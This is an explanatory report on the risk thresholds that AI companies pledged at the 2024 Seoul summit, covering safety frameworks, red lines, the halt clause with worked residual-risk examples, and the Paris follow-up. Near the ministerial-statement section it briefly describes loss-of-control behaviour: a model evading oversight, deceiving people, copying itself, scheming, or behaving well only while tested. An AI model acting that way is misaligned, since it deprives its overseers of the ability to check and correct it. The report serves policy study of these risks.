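# Intolerable-risk thresholds in the company commitments of the AI summits

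## The AI summits, company safety frameworks and red lines

An intolerable-risk threshold is the point at which an AI company says that a severe risk from one of its models would be unacceptable unless the company has adequately reduced it. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised the British and South Korean governments that they would define such thresholds for frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones in existence. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds. Four more companies have joined since. The promise, officially called the Frontier AI Safety Commitments (the Seoul commitments, for short), is voluntary. Each company writes its own thresholds and decides for itself whether a model has crossed them.

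The Seoul meeting was the second in a series of international summits. The UK hosted the first, the AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and devoted it to the dangers of the most capable models. South Korea and the UK co-hosted the AI Seoul Summit on 21 and 22 May 2024, which continued the safety agenda. France held the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, in RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, describes how the French hosts shifted the programme towards innovation and economic opportunity. India followed with the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, which aimed to spread access to AI across many more countries, and Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva in 2027. No treaty underpins the series, and nobody has the power to enforce its outcomes. After New Delhi, Oxford Martin School's *The Future of the AI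 Summit Series* still found informal governance, an ad hoc secretariat and agendas driven by each host. A promise brokered by one host can therefore drop off the next host's programme without anyone formally withdrawing it.

### Where company safety frameworks came from

Companies were writing thresholds before the Seoul summit. During 2023 METR, a research organisation then called ARC Evals that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, worked with several parties on what it called responsible scaling policies, where "scaling" means making models more capable. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) explains that in such a policy a developer writes down how much capability it can safely handle with its current protections, and the conditions under which going further would be too dangerous. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published the first such policy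 on 19 September 2023. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* says that perhaps the most notable part of the policy is a commitment to pause scaling, or delay releasing new models, whenever the company's capabilities outpace its safety procedures.

The British government took up the idea almost at once. In September 2023 the Technology Secretary, Michelle Donelan, asked leading companies to publish their safety policies. Six did so on 27 October, days before the Bletchley summit: Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. The UK Government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* announced this along with a paper of suggested practices, including "responsible capability scaling", under which a firm states in advance which risks it will monitor, whom it will notify if it finds them, and at what level of dangerous capability it would slow or pause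 its work. The government added that companies did not have to adopt any of these practices. The Seoul summit later followed much the same arrangement, in which companies drafted the policies at governments' request.

These documents have many names, including responsible scaling policy, preparedness framework and frontier safety framework, and the term "safety framework" covers them all. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies that had published one by December 2025.

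Most of the frameworks follow the if-then form described in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). If a model has capability X, the company must have mitigations Y ready, and it delays deployment or development until they are ready. Mitigations are measures that lower the risk from a model, such as training it to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring what users ask, restricting who gets access, or guarding its weights, the learned numbers that would let a thief run the model.

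The standard example is help with building a biological weapon. Building one now takes expertise that few people have, and the worry is that a model could supply it. The tripwire in the Carnegie Endowment's version of the commitment is a model's ability to advise a malicious person, step by step, so well that the person would have a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. If a model reaches that point, the company may offer it only in settings where a determined attacker would reliably fail to extract the advice. The company must also store the weights so securely that a terrorist group would be very unlikely to obtain them, because someone who has the weights can undo the refusal training. A company that cannot meet both conditions should neither deploy nor keep the model, which in practice probably means pausing development once the warning signs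 appear.

The ideal experiment to determine whether a model has crossed a biological-weapons threshold would give ordinary people basic equipment and access to the model, ask them to make and release a pathogen, and compare them with a control group that had no model. Nobody can run that experiment, so testers use approximations. They can set volunteers laboratory tasks with a harmless organism, or check how well the model answers questions about biology. As of 2024 the quicker question-and-answer tests were by far the most common, and they are easier for a model than the real task would be. A model that fails them is probably not a competent weapons adviser, but passing them is not enough to show that a model is one.

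According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), several developers announced in 2025 that new models had set off early warnings, or that they could not rule out that a threshold had been crossed, and applied stronger safeguards as a precaution. An if-then commitment can require this precaution by including a buffer, so that safeguards become due when tests suggest a model is near the threshold, before anyone has shown that it has crossed it.

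This form of commitment is appealing partly because people who disagree about AI can accept it. They only have to agree on what should happen if a dangerous capability arrives. Someone who expects such capabilities next year thinks the commitment will soon constrain companies, while someone who expects them in forty years, or never, thinks it will require little more of them than some testing.

METR wrote in 2023 that it expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient and did not intend them as a substitute for regulation. It revised that passage a month after publication because readers worried that METR would appear to be offering the policies as such a substitute. Within the first month of the idea becoming public, METR also suggested an exception to the promise to stop. If a cautious developer stopped while reckless ones continued, the pause might make things worse, so a policy could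 let the developer continue in some scenarios, provided it had exhausted other ways of preventing the danger. The developer would have to tell its staff, its board and the authorities that it was using the exception and that its own scaling was no longer safe.

### Capability thresholds, risk thresholds and residual risk

A threshold can describe what a model can do or how much harm to expect from it. The tripwire above is a capability threshold, because it depends on whether the model can walk a novice through making a weapon. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) identifies this as the most common kind in company frameworks. A risk threshold specifies a likelihood and a severity of harm. In the same example, it might be that the model must not add more than a fixed amount to the yearly chance of a biological attack that kills more than a thousand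 people.

Other dangerous industries routinely use risk thresholds. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites American aviation, where the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in ten thousand per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Bengio and colleagues note that AI companies' safety frameworks typically contain no explicit quantitative risk thresholds.

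There is a decent reason for that. Engineers have decades of records on aircraft failures, but nobody has a comparable record of people attempting biological attacks with an AI model's help. Koessler and colleagues concede that AI risk estimates are still highly unreliable. As a compromise, they recommend first deciding how much risk is acceptable, using that to work out which capabilities would be too dangerous without safeguards, and then relying mainly on capability tests. A company that skips the first step has no stated reason for where it sets its capability threshold. Koessler and colleagues also argue that regulators are ultimately the most legitimate actors to set risk thresholds, because setting them means trading a technology's benefits against other people's safety.

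The risk that remains after a company has applied its mitigations is the residual risk, and a small calculation shows how much hangs on it. Koessler and colleagues imagine a company that accepts a 0.01% increase in the risk that someone acquires a biological weapon by following a model's instructions. Treat that as a limit of 0.01 percentage points; the remaining numbers are invented. Without safeguards, the model raises the chance by 0.05 points, five times the limit. The company adds refusal training and monitoring, and estimates that together they stop nine attempts in ten:

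0.05 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.005

The residual risk is half the limit, so the company can release the model. Now suppose that the safeguards really stop only seven attempts in ten:

0.05 × (1 − 0.7) = 0.015

The release crosses the threshold. The model is equally capable in both cases. The only difference is how well the safeguards work, which is hard to measure in advance because a determined attacker may try things the company's testers never thought of.

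Under the Seoul commitments, as reproduced in *New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)*, companies may go ahead only if "they assess" that residual risk would stay below the threshold, so the companies make this judgment themselves. Koessler and colleagues warn that risk thresholds may give companies an incentive to produce artificially low risk estimates. Bengio and colleagues report that there is no established mechanism for validating a developer's decision to accept a risk before it releases a model.

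### Red lines

A red line is a limit, set in advance, that AI developers must not cross. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) traces the idea to arms control, international humanitarian law and the ethics of absolute constraints, the view that some acts are wrong whatever good they might do. The idea entered the AI debate before the Seoul summit. In March 2024, scientists including the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao met in Beijing and called for red lines in AI development, as *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024) records. The largest campaign since is the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched at the UN General Assembly in September 2025. It urges governments to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026 and defines red lines as prohibitions on things too dangerous to permit "under any circumstances".

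Those last three words mark the difference from a company threshold. In the biological weapon example, an unconditional red line on the capability would mean that no developer may release a model able to walk a novice through making the weapon, however good the model's refusal training. Before the model reached the market, the developer would have to show that it lacked the capability. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that the international debate largely places the burden of proof on the developer at that stage. A conditional threshold lets a developer build and sell the same model as long as someone judges the safeguards adequate.

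Some proposals for red lines would prohibit uses or behaviours rather than capabilities. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, separates prohibited uses by people from prohibited behaviours by systems. Its biological example is a rule about behaviour, requiring the system to refuse every request for help with a weapon, even from a user who is trying to trick it. The model could still contain the dangerous knowledge. This requirement seems similar to a company's refusal training, and may be the same thing in engineering terms.

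Policymakers, regulators and experts, rather than developers, would draw the boundary. Developers would have to demonstrate in advance, with high confidence, that their systems stay inside it, much as the operator of a nuclear plant must prove a very low chance of failure before switching it on. A developer that could not do this would have to redesign its system. According to the post, developers of current language models probably could not do it. Read literally, even the behavioural version might therefore keep today's models off the market, a far stricter requirement than any company set itself in Seoul.

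People use the term "red line" loosely. The Global Call cites the Seoul summit as evidence that major AI companies have acknowledged the need for red lines. This is a generous reading, because the companies acknowledged a need for thresholds above which risk would be intolerable without adequate mitigation. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an interview study, uses "red line" for a threshold that triggers a large response from developers or governments, which is closer to an if-then commitment than to an absolute prohibition.

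In practice, a conditional threshold can have the same effect as a red line. If a capability is so dangerous that no available safeguard is good enough, a company that keeps to its threshold has to stop. METR anticipated this in 2023, suggesting that a policy might commit a developer to an indefinite pause if its model had the potential to cause human extinction. The Seoul halt clause covers the same situation, since companies promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if mitigations cannot keep its risks below the thresholds. But under a company pledge, the company itself has to conclude that the safeguards are inadequate, after it has spent heavily on the model and when rivals may be about to release theirs.

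A flat prohibition, which leaves no room for judgement, has a real drawback. As METR pointed out, the capabilities that would help someone build a weapon seem likely to arrive together with ones that help medical researchers, and a prohibition would give up both. A developer that could reliably block the misuse could otherwise keep offering the rest. Some of the researchers in the 2026 interviews raised a similar worry about drawing red lines too early, and one, who used to work at a frontier lab, called a red line "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". A red line will sometimes stop a model that would have been fine, but a developer can't get past it with an optimistic estimate of how many attacks its safeguards stop.

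## Seoul 2024: what companies and ministers promised

The Seoul commitments depend on estimates of that kind. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces them in full. They consist of a preamble, eight numbered paragraphs and a few definitions. The two host governments announced the commitments on 21 May 2024, but only the companies took on duties under them.

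Nine of the sixteen original signatories are based in the United States: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others are Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai from China. Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai joined in February 2025 (MLex, 2025).

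Before the summit, the creators of the commitments approached Chinese developers about joining, but only Zhipu signed, according to *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025). Singer cautions that this does not necessarily mean the others lacked interest. In December 2024, DeepSeek and sixteen other Chinese companies signed a domestic pledge that closely resembles the Seoul commitments on testing and transparency but lacks their focus on limits that a model should not cross. Singer suggests that such limits may have looked too restrictive while Beijing wanted AI to boost the economy.

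*From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI regulation, traces the company pledge to the safety frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already adopted. The pledge therefore required fairly little that was new from those three. Most of the other signatories had to write a framework from scratch and publish it by the Paris summit. All sixteen companies also reaffirmed existing good practices, such as red-teaming (attacking one's own model to find its failures), protecting unreleased weights and helping users recognise AI-generated content.

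### Assessing risks and setting thresholds

Under paragraph I, companies must assess the risks of their frontier models throughout a model's life, including before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They should consider what the model can do, where people will use it, how well the safeguards work, and what internal and external testers have found.

Belfield (2025) explains in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* that developers can't perfectly predict a model's abilities from the data and computing power they put into it, so unexpected abilities can appear partway through training. A company that promises to keep developing a model only while its risks stay tolerable therefore has to watch for them during training.

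*New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)*, an early forum post on the pledge, criticized it for not addressing internal deployment, where a company uses an unreleased model itself, perhaps to help build the next one. The criticism is partly right, because paragraph I singles out only training and deployment, but a promise that covers the whole "AI lifecycle" ought to include models used inside the company.

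In Paragraph II, companies promise to set out the thresholds at which severe risks from a model, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". The phrase does not specify who makes that judgment. In practice the company does, and it must also monitor how close a model has come to the threshold.

Companies should define their thresholds with input from "trusted actors", including, "as appropriate", their home governments, meaning the governments of the countries where they have their headquarters. The commitments do not define a trusted actor, so a company could plausibly consult a government institute, a university or a consultancy that it pays. A company can also choose a weaker threshold than its government advises and still keep this part of the promise. The UK, which helped to broker the pledge, is not the home government of any of the sixteen companies, unless London-based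 Google DeepMind is counted separately from its Californian parent.

Each threshold should come with an explanation of how the company chose it and specific examples of when a model would pose an intolerable risk. A proper explanation would be hard to write, because it would have to address the three trade-offs that Koessler and colleagues list behind any acceptable level of risk: how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of safeguards should count, and how to handle uncertainty about both. A company that published its answers would give outsiders specific judgments to dispute. Examples also help, because a reader who can't evaluate a threshold in the abstract may still have a view on whether a particular scenario belongs above or below it.

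In paragraph II, companies commit more firmly to some steps than to others. They "will" set out thresholds and assess breaches, but they "should" take input, give reasons and examples, and align their thresholds with international agreements. A company that publishes a threshold without reasons therefore keeps its firmer commitment to set one out, but falls short of what it said it should do.

A footnote adds another requirement: "It should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached." That rules out thresholds that depend on the company's state of mind. In 2018 Google promised that, where there was a material risk of harm, it would proceed only if it believed the benefits substantially outweighed the risks. Koessler and colleagues call this a very vague risk threshold. An outsider would struggle to show that Google had breached it, because the test is what Google believes.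 A company could instead promise that novices with its model will not complete a certain laboratory task more than twice as often as novices without it, which anyone able to run the trial could check. But the footnote does not specify who must be able to check, so a threshold that only the company's own staff can test would seem to qualify.

Companies may base thresholds on model capabilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place, the setting in which the model is used, or other factors. Because capability thresholds and risk thresholds are both acceptable, two signatories can publish thresholds that cannot be compared. Yi Zeng, who directs the Center for Long-term AI in China, raised this problem in the reactions that the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* collected on the day. He said that thresholds need to be interoperable,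 so that safety measures protect others as well as the company that adopts them.

The companies also choose which risks count as severe. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, by Raman and colleagues at UC Berkeley, starts from the lack of a common definition of intolerable risk. Their first draft, in November 2024, covered only malicious uses of a model's capabilities. After workshops and comments, they widened it to include discrimination, economic disruption and other harms that accumulate slowly. Signatories also emphasized different risks. In his comment on the pledge, Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, praised the industry's focus on misinformation, data security and bias, which are very different concerns from biological weapons.

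These commitments apply only to frontier AI. Koessler and colleagues noticed that an earlier British definition referred to "today's most advanced models", while the Seoul definition drops "today's". A company's duties therefore apply to models that match or exceed the best in existence at the time. A model that was at the frontier in 2024 can fall outside the commitments two years later because better ones have appeared, even if it is just as dangerous as before. A signatory whose newest model trails the leading ones could argue that it has nothing to assess.

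Under Paragraph III, companies must explain how they will find and apply measures that keep risks within their thresholds, such as changing a model's behaviour or putting strong security around "unreleased model weights". The word "unreleased" matters because some signatories, including Meta and the Technology Innovation Institute, publish weights for anyone to download, which the commitments do not forbid. A company that publishes weights has to account for the risk that users will remove the safeguards, since it can't recall the model.

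### The halt clause

Under Paragraph IV, a company must set out explicitly the procedure it will follow when a model reaches a threshold. The procedure must allow further development and deployment only if the company assesses that residual risk would stay below the threshold. "In the extreme", when no mitigation the company can apply would bring the risk below the threshold, it commits "not to develop or deploy" the model at all.

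Some notation makes the condition easier to see. Call the threshold T. Call a package of mitigations m, and let R(m) be the residual risk after the company has applied that package. The company may go ahead if it has at least one package for which

R(m) < T

The company must stop only if R(m) ≥ T for every package m that it can apply. A risk equal to T counts as failure because the promise is to keep risks below the threshold. Even if a model's risk without safeguards is far above T, the company can continue if one package brings the risk below T.

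All the numbers in this example are invented. A company decides its model must not add more than 0.2 percentage points to the yearly chance of a cyberattack that does a billion dollars of damage. It expects four capable groups to attempt such an attack with the model's help each year, and estimates that the model would add 0.5 points to each group's chance of success. Without safeguards, the model adds roughly 4 × 0.5 = 2 points, ten times the limit. The company then considers three packages of safeguards.

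| Package of mitigations | Share of attempts stopped | Residual risk, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | 60% | 2 × 0.40 = 0.8 |
| Refusal training, monitoring and account bans | 85% | 2 × 0.15 = 0.3 |
| All of these, with sale only to vetted customers | 95% | 2 × 0.05 = 0.1 |

The company can't offer the model to the general public because refusal training and monitoring leave the risk above 0.2. It can sell it to vetted customers, and the halt clause does not apply.

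If the company instead expects vetting to raise the share of attempts stopped to only 88%, the best package leaves 2 × 0.12 = 0.24 points, so every package fails and the company has to stop. But it might also lower its estimate of how many groups would attempt an attack from four to three. The unmitigated risk would then fall to 1.5 points and the best package would leave 1.5 × 0.12 = 0.18, so the company could go ahead with the same model and the same safeguards.

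The company estimates the number of attackers, the help they would get from the model and the share of them its safeguards would stop. It also chooses the limit of 0.2 and draws up the list of packages. An outsider who wanted to show that the company should have stopped would have to challenge one of those figures, probably without seeing the tests behind it.

A company gains nothing by declaring a package of safeguards too expensive, because removing it from the list leaves fewer ways to bring risk below the threshold T and makes a halt more likely. The company is instead tempted to overstate how well the cheaper packages work.

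It is unclear whether keeping a model in-house counts as a mitigation. If it does, the halt clause stops development only when the model is too risky even in-house, for instance because spies could steal its weights or because it might escape its developers' control. A company that couldn't make a public release safe could still keep training the model and using it internally. If it doesn't count, that company would have to stop developing the model as well. The phrase "develop or deploy" fits either reading, and the difference matters greatly to a company that expects to do much of its research with its own models.

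A halt can be temporary, since it ends once a new safeguard brings R(m) below T. Paragraph V commits companies to keep investing in better risk assessment and mitigation, and to look for additional mitigations where they need them. Yoshua Bengio evidently understood halts as temporary, because in the British announcement he welcomed commitments to halt dangerous models "until they can make them safe".

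### Accountability and transparency

Paragraph VI commits companies to adhere to the first five paragraphs, partly by assigning roles, responsibilities and enough resources to do so. No outside body receives the power to inspect a company or rule that it has broken its commitments.

That makes paragraph VII important, which commits companies to disclose publicly how they implement all the preceding paragraphs. They can withhold details if publishing them might increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". They should still share those details with trusted actors, including their home governments, "as appropriate".

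Belfield shows how these exceptions might work for a single training run. A company could announce publicly that its security is good enough to meet its commitments, but tell only its home government which of the five levels on a scale from RAND, an American research institute, it has reached, because publishing the details would help an attacker. Commercial secrets require a different judgement. A company may not want rivals to know when a training run will finish, because they could time their own releases to beat it, but schools, job centres and the institutes that test models would all benefit from the warning. Belfield stresses that commercial sensitivity alone doesn't justify silence under the commitment, and that the company has to weigh it against the public benefit.

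He also thinks the burden would be light, since companies already hold the information. Governments could also check the disclosures against each other, because a training run's expected length, computing power, data and resulting capability should roughly fit together. If a company predicted a modest model from an enormous run, a government could ask why.

The company does the weighing itself, and it has an obvious interest in the result. At Bletchley, four major developers had voluntarily agreed to open their models to the UK's AI Safety Institute for testing before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* cites a Politico report from late April 2024, weeks before Seoul, that three of the four had not yet provided access. Computer Weekly asked the British technology department whether voluntary commitments were enough given this, and when it would push for mandatory ones. A spokesperson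 replied that the agreements "speak for themselves".

In paragraph VIII, companies promise to explain "how, if at all," governments, civil society, academics and the public take part in assessing the risks of their models, the adequacy of their frameworks and whether the companies follow those frameworks. A company can keep this promise by saying that none of these groups take part.

### What the qualifiers permit

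Several small phrases in the commitments give the companies room.

| Phrase | Where it appears | What a company may do |
|---|---|---|
| "as appropriate" | Twice in I, once each in II and VII | Judge when to assess risks around training, which evaluations to consider, and when to consult or inform its home government |
| "they assess" | IV | Rely on its own estimate of residual risk |
| "in the extreme" | IV | Treat a halt as the last resort, after considering every mitigation it has |
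| "disproportionate to the societal benefit" | VII | Withhold commercial information after weighing the public benefit itself |
| "if at all" | VIII | Leave outsiders out, provided it discloses this |
| "may evolve" | Preamble | Change its approach to any of the eight paragraphs, provided it publishes its reasons |

Most of these are ordinary drafting for a document that had to suit sixteen companies in six countries. "May evolve" is more important, because it covers the thresholds themselves. The commitments set no period of notice and no limit on how far a threshold may move. The company in the example above, with a residual risk of 0.24 against a limit of 0.2, could therefore raise the limit to 0.3, publish an explanation and carry on. One could reasonably object that moving a threshold after a model has crossed it contradicts paragraph IV, which refers to "pre-defined" thresholds.

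There is a reasonable case for the flexibility. The preamble justifies it by "the evolving state of the science", and OpenAI's Anna Makanju said her company was particularly glad to endorse the emphasis on refining approaches. Some of the thresholds that companies wrote in 2024 were bound to be too strict or too loose. In return for the flexibility, the commitments require companies to tell the public when they revise their approach.

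### Did the companies promise to halt development?

News reports tended to summarise the pledge as a promise to stop. ITPro's headline, *Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, and Google just promised to halt AI development*, continues with the condition "if models are too dangerous", but the article then says the companies would cease further development if a model breached the limits. Sloan (2024), in *Tech companies have agreed to an AI ‘kill switch’*, similarly described a policy of halting development once a model had passed certain risk thresholds. Both articles later quote the halt clause correctly, but their summaries omit the step in which a company tries to bring the risk back down and, if it thinks it has succeeded, continues.

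SecurityWeek's *AI Companies Make Fresh Safety Promise at Seoul Summit* correctly reported that companies would have to stop if they could not mitigate the risks. But it also used the misleading image of a "kill switch", which turns off a machine that is already running. The companies promised to make a decision under certain conditions, and none of them promised to build a shutdown device.

The meaning of a quotation from Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, shifted in the same way. In the British announcement, she called for international agreement on "red lines" where AI development would become unacceptably dangerous "without adequate mitigation". Computer Weekly omitted those last three words. Barnes was describing the conditional thresholds that the companies had agreed to write, but the shortened quotation makes her seem to want lines that developers could not cross whatever safeguards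 they had.

Michelle Donelan, the British Technology Secretary, understated what the companies had promised. In the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, she said they were setting thresholds beyond which "they won't release their models". The companies had also promised to halt development, which is a much more demanding commitment.

So the press claim is true, but with important conditions. Companies promised to halt development if, by their own assessment, no mitigation available to them could keep a risk below a threshold they had set themselves. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) calls this "a strong pre-commitment" that ensures emergency prevention takes precedence over commercial pressure to deploy. That description fits the consequence, which is severe, but it is too generous about the trigger, because commercial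 pressure can influence every estimate that goes into it. Sloan also pointed out at the time that competitors who had not signed were free to ignore the pledge.

Supporters mostly valued the pledge as a step towards regulation and public scrutiny. Bengio said other regulatory measures would "obviously" have to accompany it. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, thought it would help lay the foundation for domestic regulation. Ben Garfinkel, who directs the Centre for the Governance of AI, expected it to help the public judge whether individual companies were doing enough. The early forum post's author thought the pledge was close to the best available short of every company adopting a specific policy, but doubted that it would help the public in this way. People paid almost no attention to what the existing frameworks contained or whether companies followed them, the author observed, and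 might not notice if a company published a basically meaningless one.

Researchers at the Ada Lovelace Institute thought voluntary arrangements were inadequate, ITPro reported. They compared AI with medicines, where regulators set the standards companies must meet and decide whether a product goes on sale. They wanted British regulators to have the power to block the release of AI models that appear too unsafe.

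Other observers gave the pledge little attention. CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit*, an early assessment from a Washington think tank, credited the summit with at least two substantive outcomes, both concerning the government institutes that test AI models. A year later, however, *From Turing to Tomorrow* ranked the company pledge as the summit's most significant result.

### The ministers' statement of 22 May

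Governments made their own promises in Seoul, in separate documents that the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) brings together. On 21 May, the leaders of ten countries and the European Union issued the Seoul Declaration, in which they "welcome" a plan for cooperation on AI safety science but only "note" the company commitments, which in diplomatic language means acknowledging them without endorsing them.

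The Seoul Ministerial Statement followed on 22 May, backed by 27 countries and the EU. These included the United States, Canada, France, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, so the home government of every original company signatory except Zhipu backed the statement. China attended the ministers' meeting in person but, as MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024) reported, did not join the agreement.

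In their statement, the ministers wrote that they "plan to collaborate" with companies, civil society and academics to identify risk thresholds, "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the Paris summit. No minister promised to adopt or enforce a threshold, so a government could take part in this work, reject every proposal and still keep its word. The British government presented the statement as countries agreeing for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds. Computer Weekly went further in the headline of its *AI Seoul Summit* report on the second day, writing that the nations were "to set red lines on AI risk".

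Raman and colleagues nevertheless read the plan as a sign that governments wanted to challenge the limits that companies set for themselves. They may be right, since the ministers did recognise a role for themselves in establishing frameworks to manage the risks of frontier models in their own jurisdictions, and an increasing role in promoting credible external evaluations. A government would need to do both to check a company's thresholds rather than take them on trust.

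Two paragraphs name capabilities that could pose severe risks. Paragraph 1.3 covers models that could "meaningfully assist" non-state actors, such as terrorist groups, in developing, producing, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons, or the means of delivering them. This is close to the capability threshold that companies were already using, though the ministers did not define "meaningfully".

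Paragraph 1.4 concerns loss of control, in which a model evades human oversight by getting around its safeguards, manipulating and deceiving people, or copying and adapting itself without explicit human permission. The ministers referred to a "capability or propensity" to do this. A capability is something a model can do when prompted, while a propensity is a tendency to do it in ordinary use. Propensity is harder to test for, since a deceptive model might behave well during the test. The ministers also conceded that they needed more empirical data on models that act with a high degree of autonomy. They still went further on loss of control than the companies had the day before. The early forum post criticized the company commitments for containing nothing on scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developers.

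Neither paragraph mentions cyberattacks, although the frameworks of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all cover them.

The ministers also set out to identify the threshold at which a risk would be severe without appropriate mitigations, whereas the companies had promised to identify the threshold at which a severe risk would be intolerable without adequate mitigation. Some people may judge a severe risk worth running for the sake of the benefits. With an agreed ministerial threshold, companies would have known which models needed careful handling, but they would still have decided for themselves which risks were intolerable.

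*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* treats these two Seoul texts as the beginning of efforts to draw red lines for AI, although the scientists in Beijing had called for red lines two months earlier. The two texts depend on each other. Under paragraph II of the company pledge, thresholds should align with relevant international agreements to which a company's home government is a party. In May 2024 no such agreement set a threshold for AI capabilities. The nearest candidates were the ones the ministers cited in paragraph 1.3: the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention, and UN Security Council Resolution 1540, which obliges states to keep such weapons out of the hands of non-state actors. These instruments put duties on states, and none specifies how much help a model may give a novice before the help becomes intolerable.

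Shared thresholds from the ministers could have filled the gap, but the timetable made this difficult. Companies owed their frameworks by the Paris summit, and the ministers hoped to have proposals ready for consideration only shortly before it. Even if both had kept to schedule, companies would have had finished frameworks to align with thresholds that were still in draft. Each side also expected help from the other, since companies were to take input from governments and governments were to identify thresholds in partnership with companies. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) found that no authoritative and universally accepted set of thresholds had yet appeared. Even if the ministers had turned their plan into an agreement, Zhipu would have had no duty to align with it unless China joined.

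## Paris 2025: the deadline for frameworks and shared thresholds

In Seoul, companies had promised to publish their safety frameworks by the AI Action Summit in Paris, which opened on 10 February 2025, and ministers had hoped to have proposals for shared risk thresholds ready to discuss there. Most of the leading developers published something around the deadline. The leaders' statement from Paris contains no thresholds, and the companies' frameworks got very little attention at the summit.

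### Which companies published a framework

The list of signatories grew just before the deadline. On 7 February the British government updated its page on the commitments, and MLex spotted four new names. They were Nvidia, which dominates the design of AI chips; Magic, a Californian company trying to build artificial general intelligence by automating research and programming; and MiniMax and 01.AI, two Chinese developers of language models. Nominally, all four had three days to publish a framework. Magic and Nvidia had done so by March, while MiniMax and 01.AI still hadn't in December.

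METR keeps a public index of safety frameworks called *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. An early, undated version lists eleven companies. METR counted twelve in its March 2025 report because Nvidia had published its framework by then, so the early version probably dates from the weeks around the summit. METR counted the same twelve in December 2025.

| Signatories | Early 2025 | March 2025 | December 2025 |
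|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI | Framework | Framework | Framework |
| xAI | Draft | Draft | Framework |
| Nvidia | None | Framework | Framework |
| IBM, Samsung | Narrower document | Narrower document | Narrower document |
| 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu | None | None | None |
| Total with a framework or draft | 11 of 20 | 12 of 20 | 12 of 20 |

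According to METR, IBM summarised its existing governance practices without writing a framework for severe risks, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs directly on devices such as phones. In the text that AGORA reproduces, the signatories promised a framework "focused on severe risks", so IBM's document doesn't seem to be enough. The deadline made no exception for companies without a frontier model, so it applied to Samsung even though a model small enough for a phone is nowhere near the frontier. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* takes the strict view and counts eight of the twenty signatories as having failed to honour their commitment.

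The four later signatories hardly change the proportion of companies with a framework or a draft. Ten of the original sixteen signatories had one by the time of METR's early list, and two of the four later signatories had one by March.

Peter Wildeford, a forecaster who was otherwise scathing about Paris, applauded the new frameworks from Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and xAI in *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit* and credited the summit with a strong role in bringing them about. He also observed that a voluntary commitment now covered every top AI company investing billions of dollars.

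The timing supports him. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were known for such frameworks when the companies made the pledge, and the number reached eleven around the time of the summit. After the deadline, METR's count did not change between March and December. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon had a head start, since they had already published safety policies at the British government's request in 2023. But the fixed date seems to have prompted companies to publish frameworks that might otherwise have taken much longer.

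Mistral AI was the most awkward of the companies that missed the deadline. It is France's leading AI developer, and one of its co-founders, Cédric O, is a former French digital minister. Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* describes endless promotion of Mistral and other French start-ups at the event, yet Mistral had not published the framework it had promised for the summit. France, as the host and Mistral's home government, was better placed than anyone to ask for it. Wildeford was less worried about the missing framework than about how little anyone seemed to care. He argued that a voluntary commitment works only if people care enough to shame a company into keeping it.

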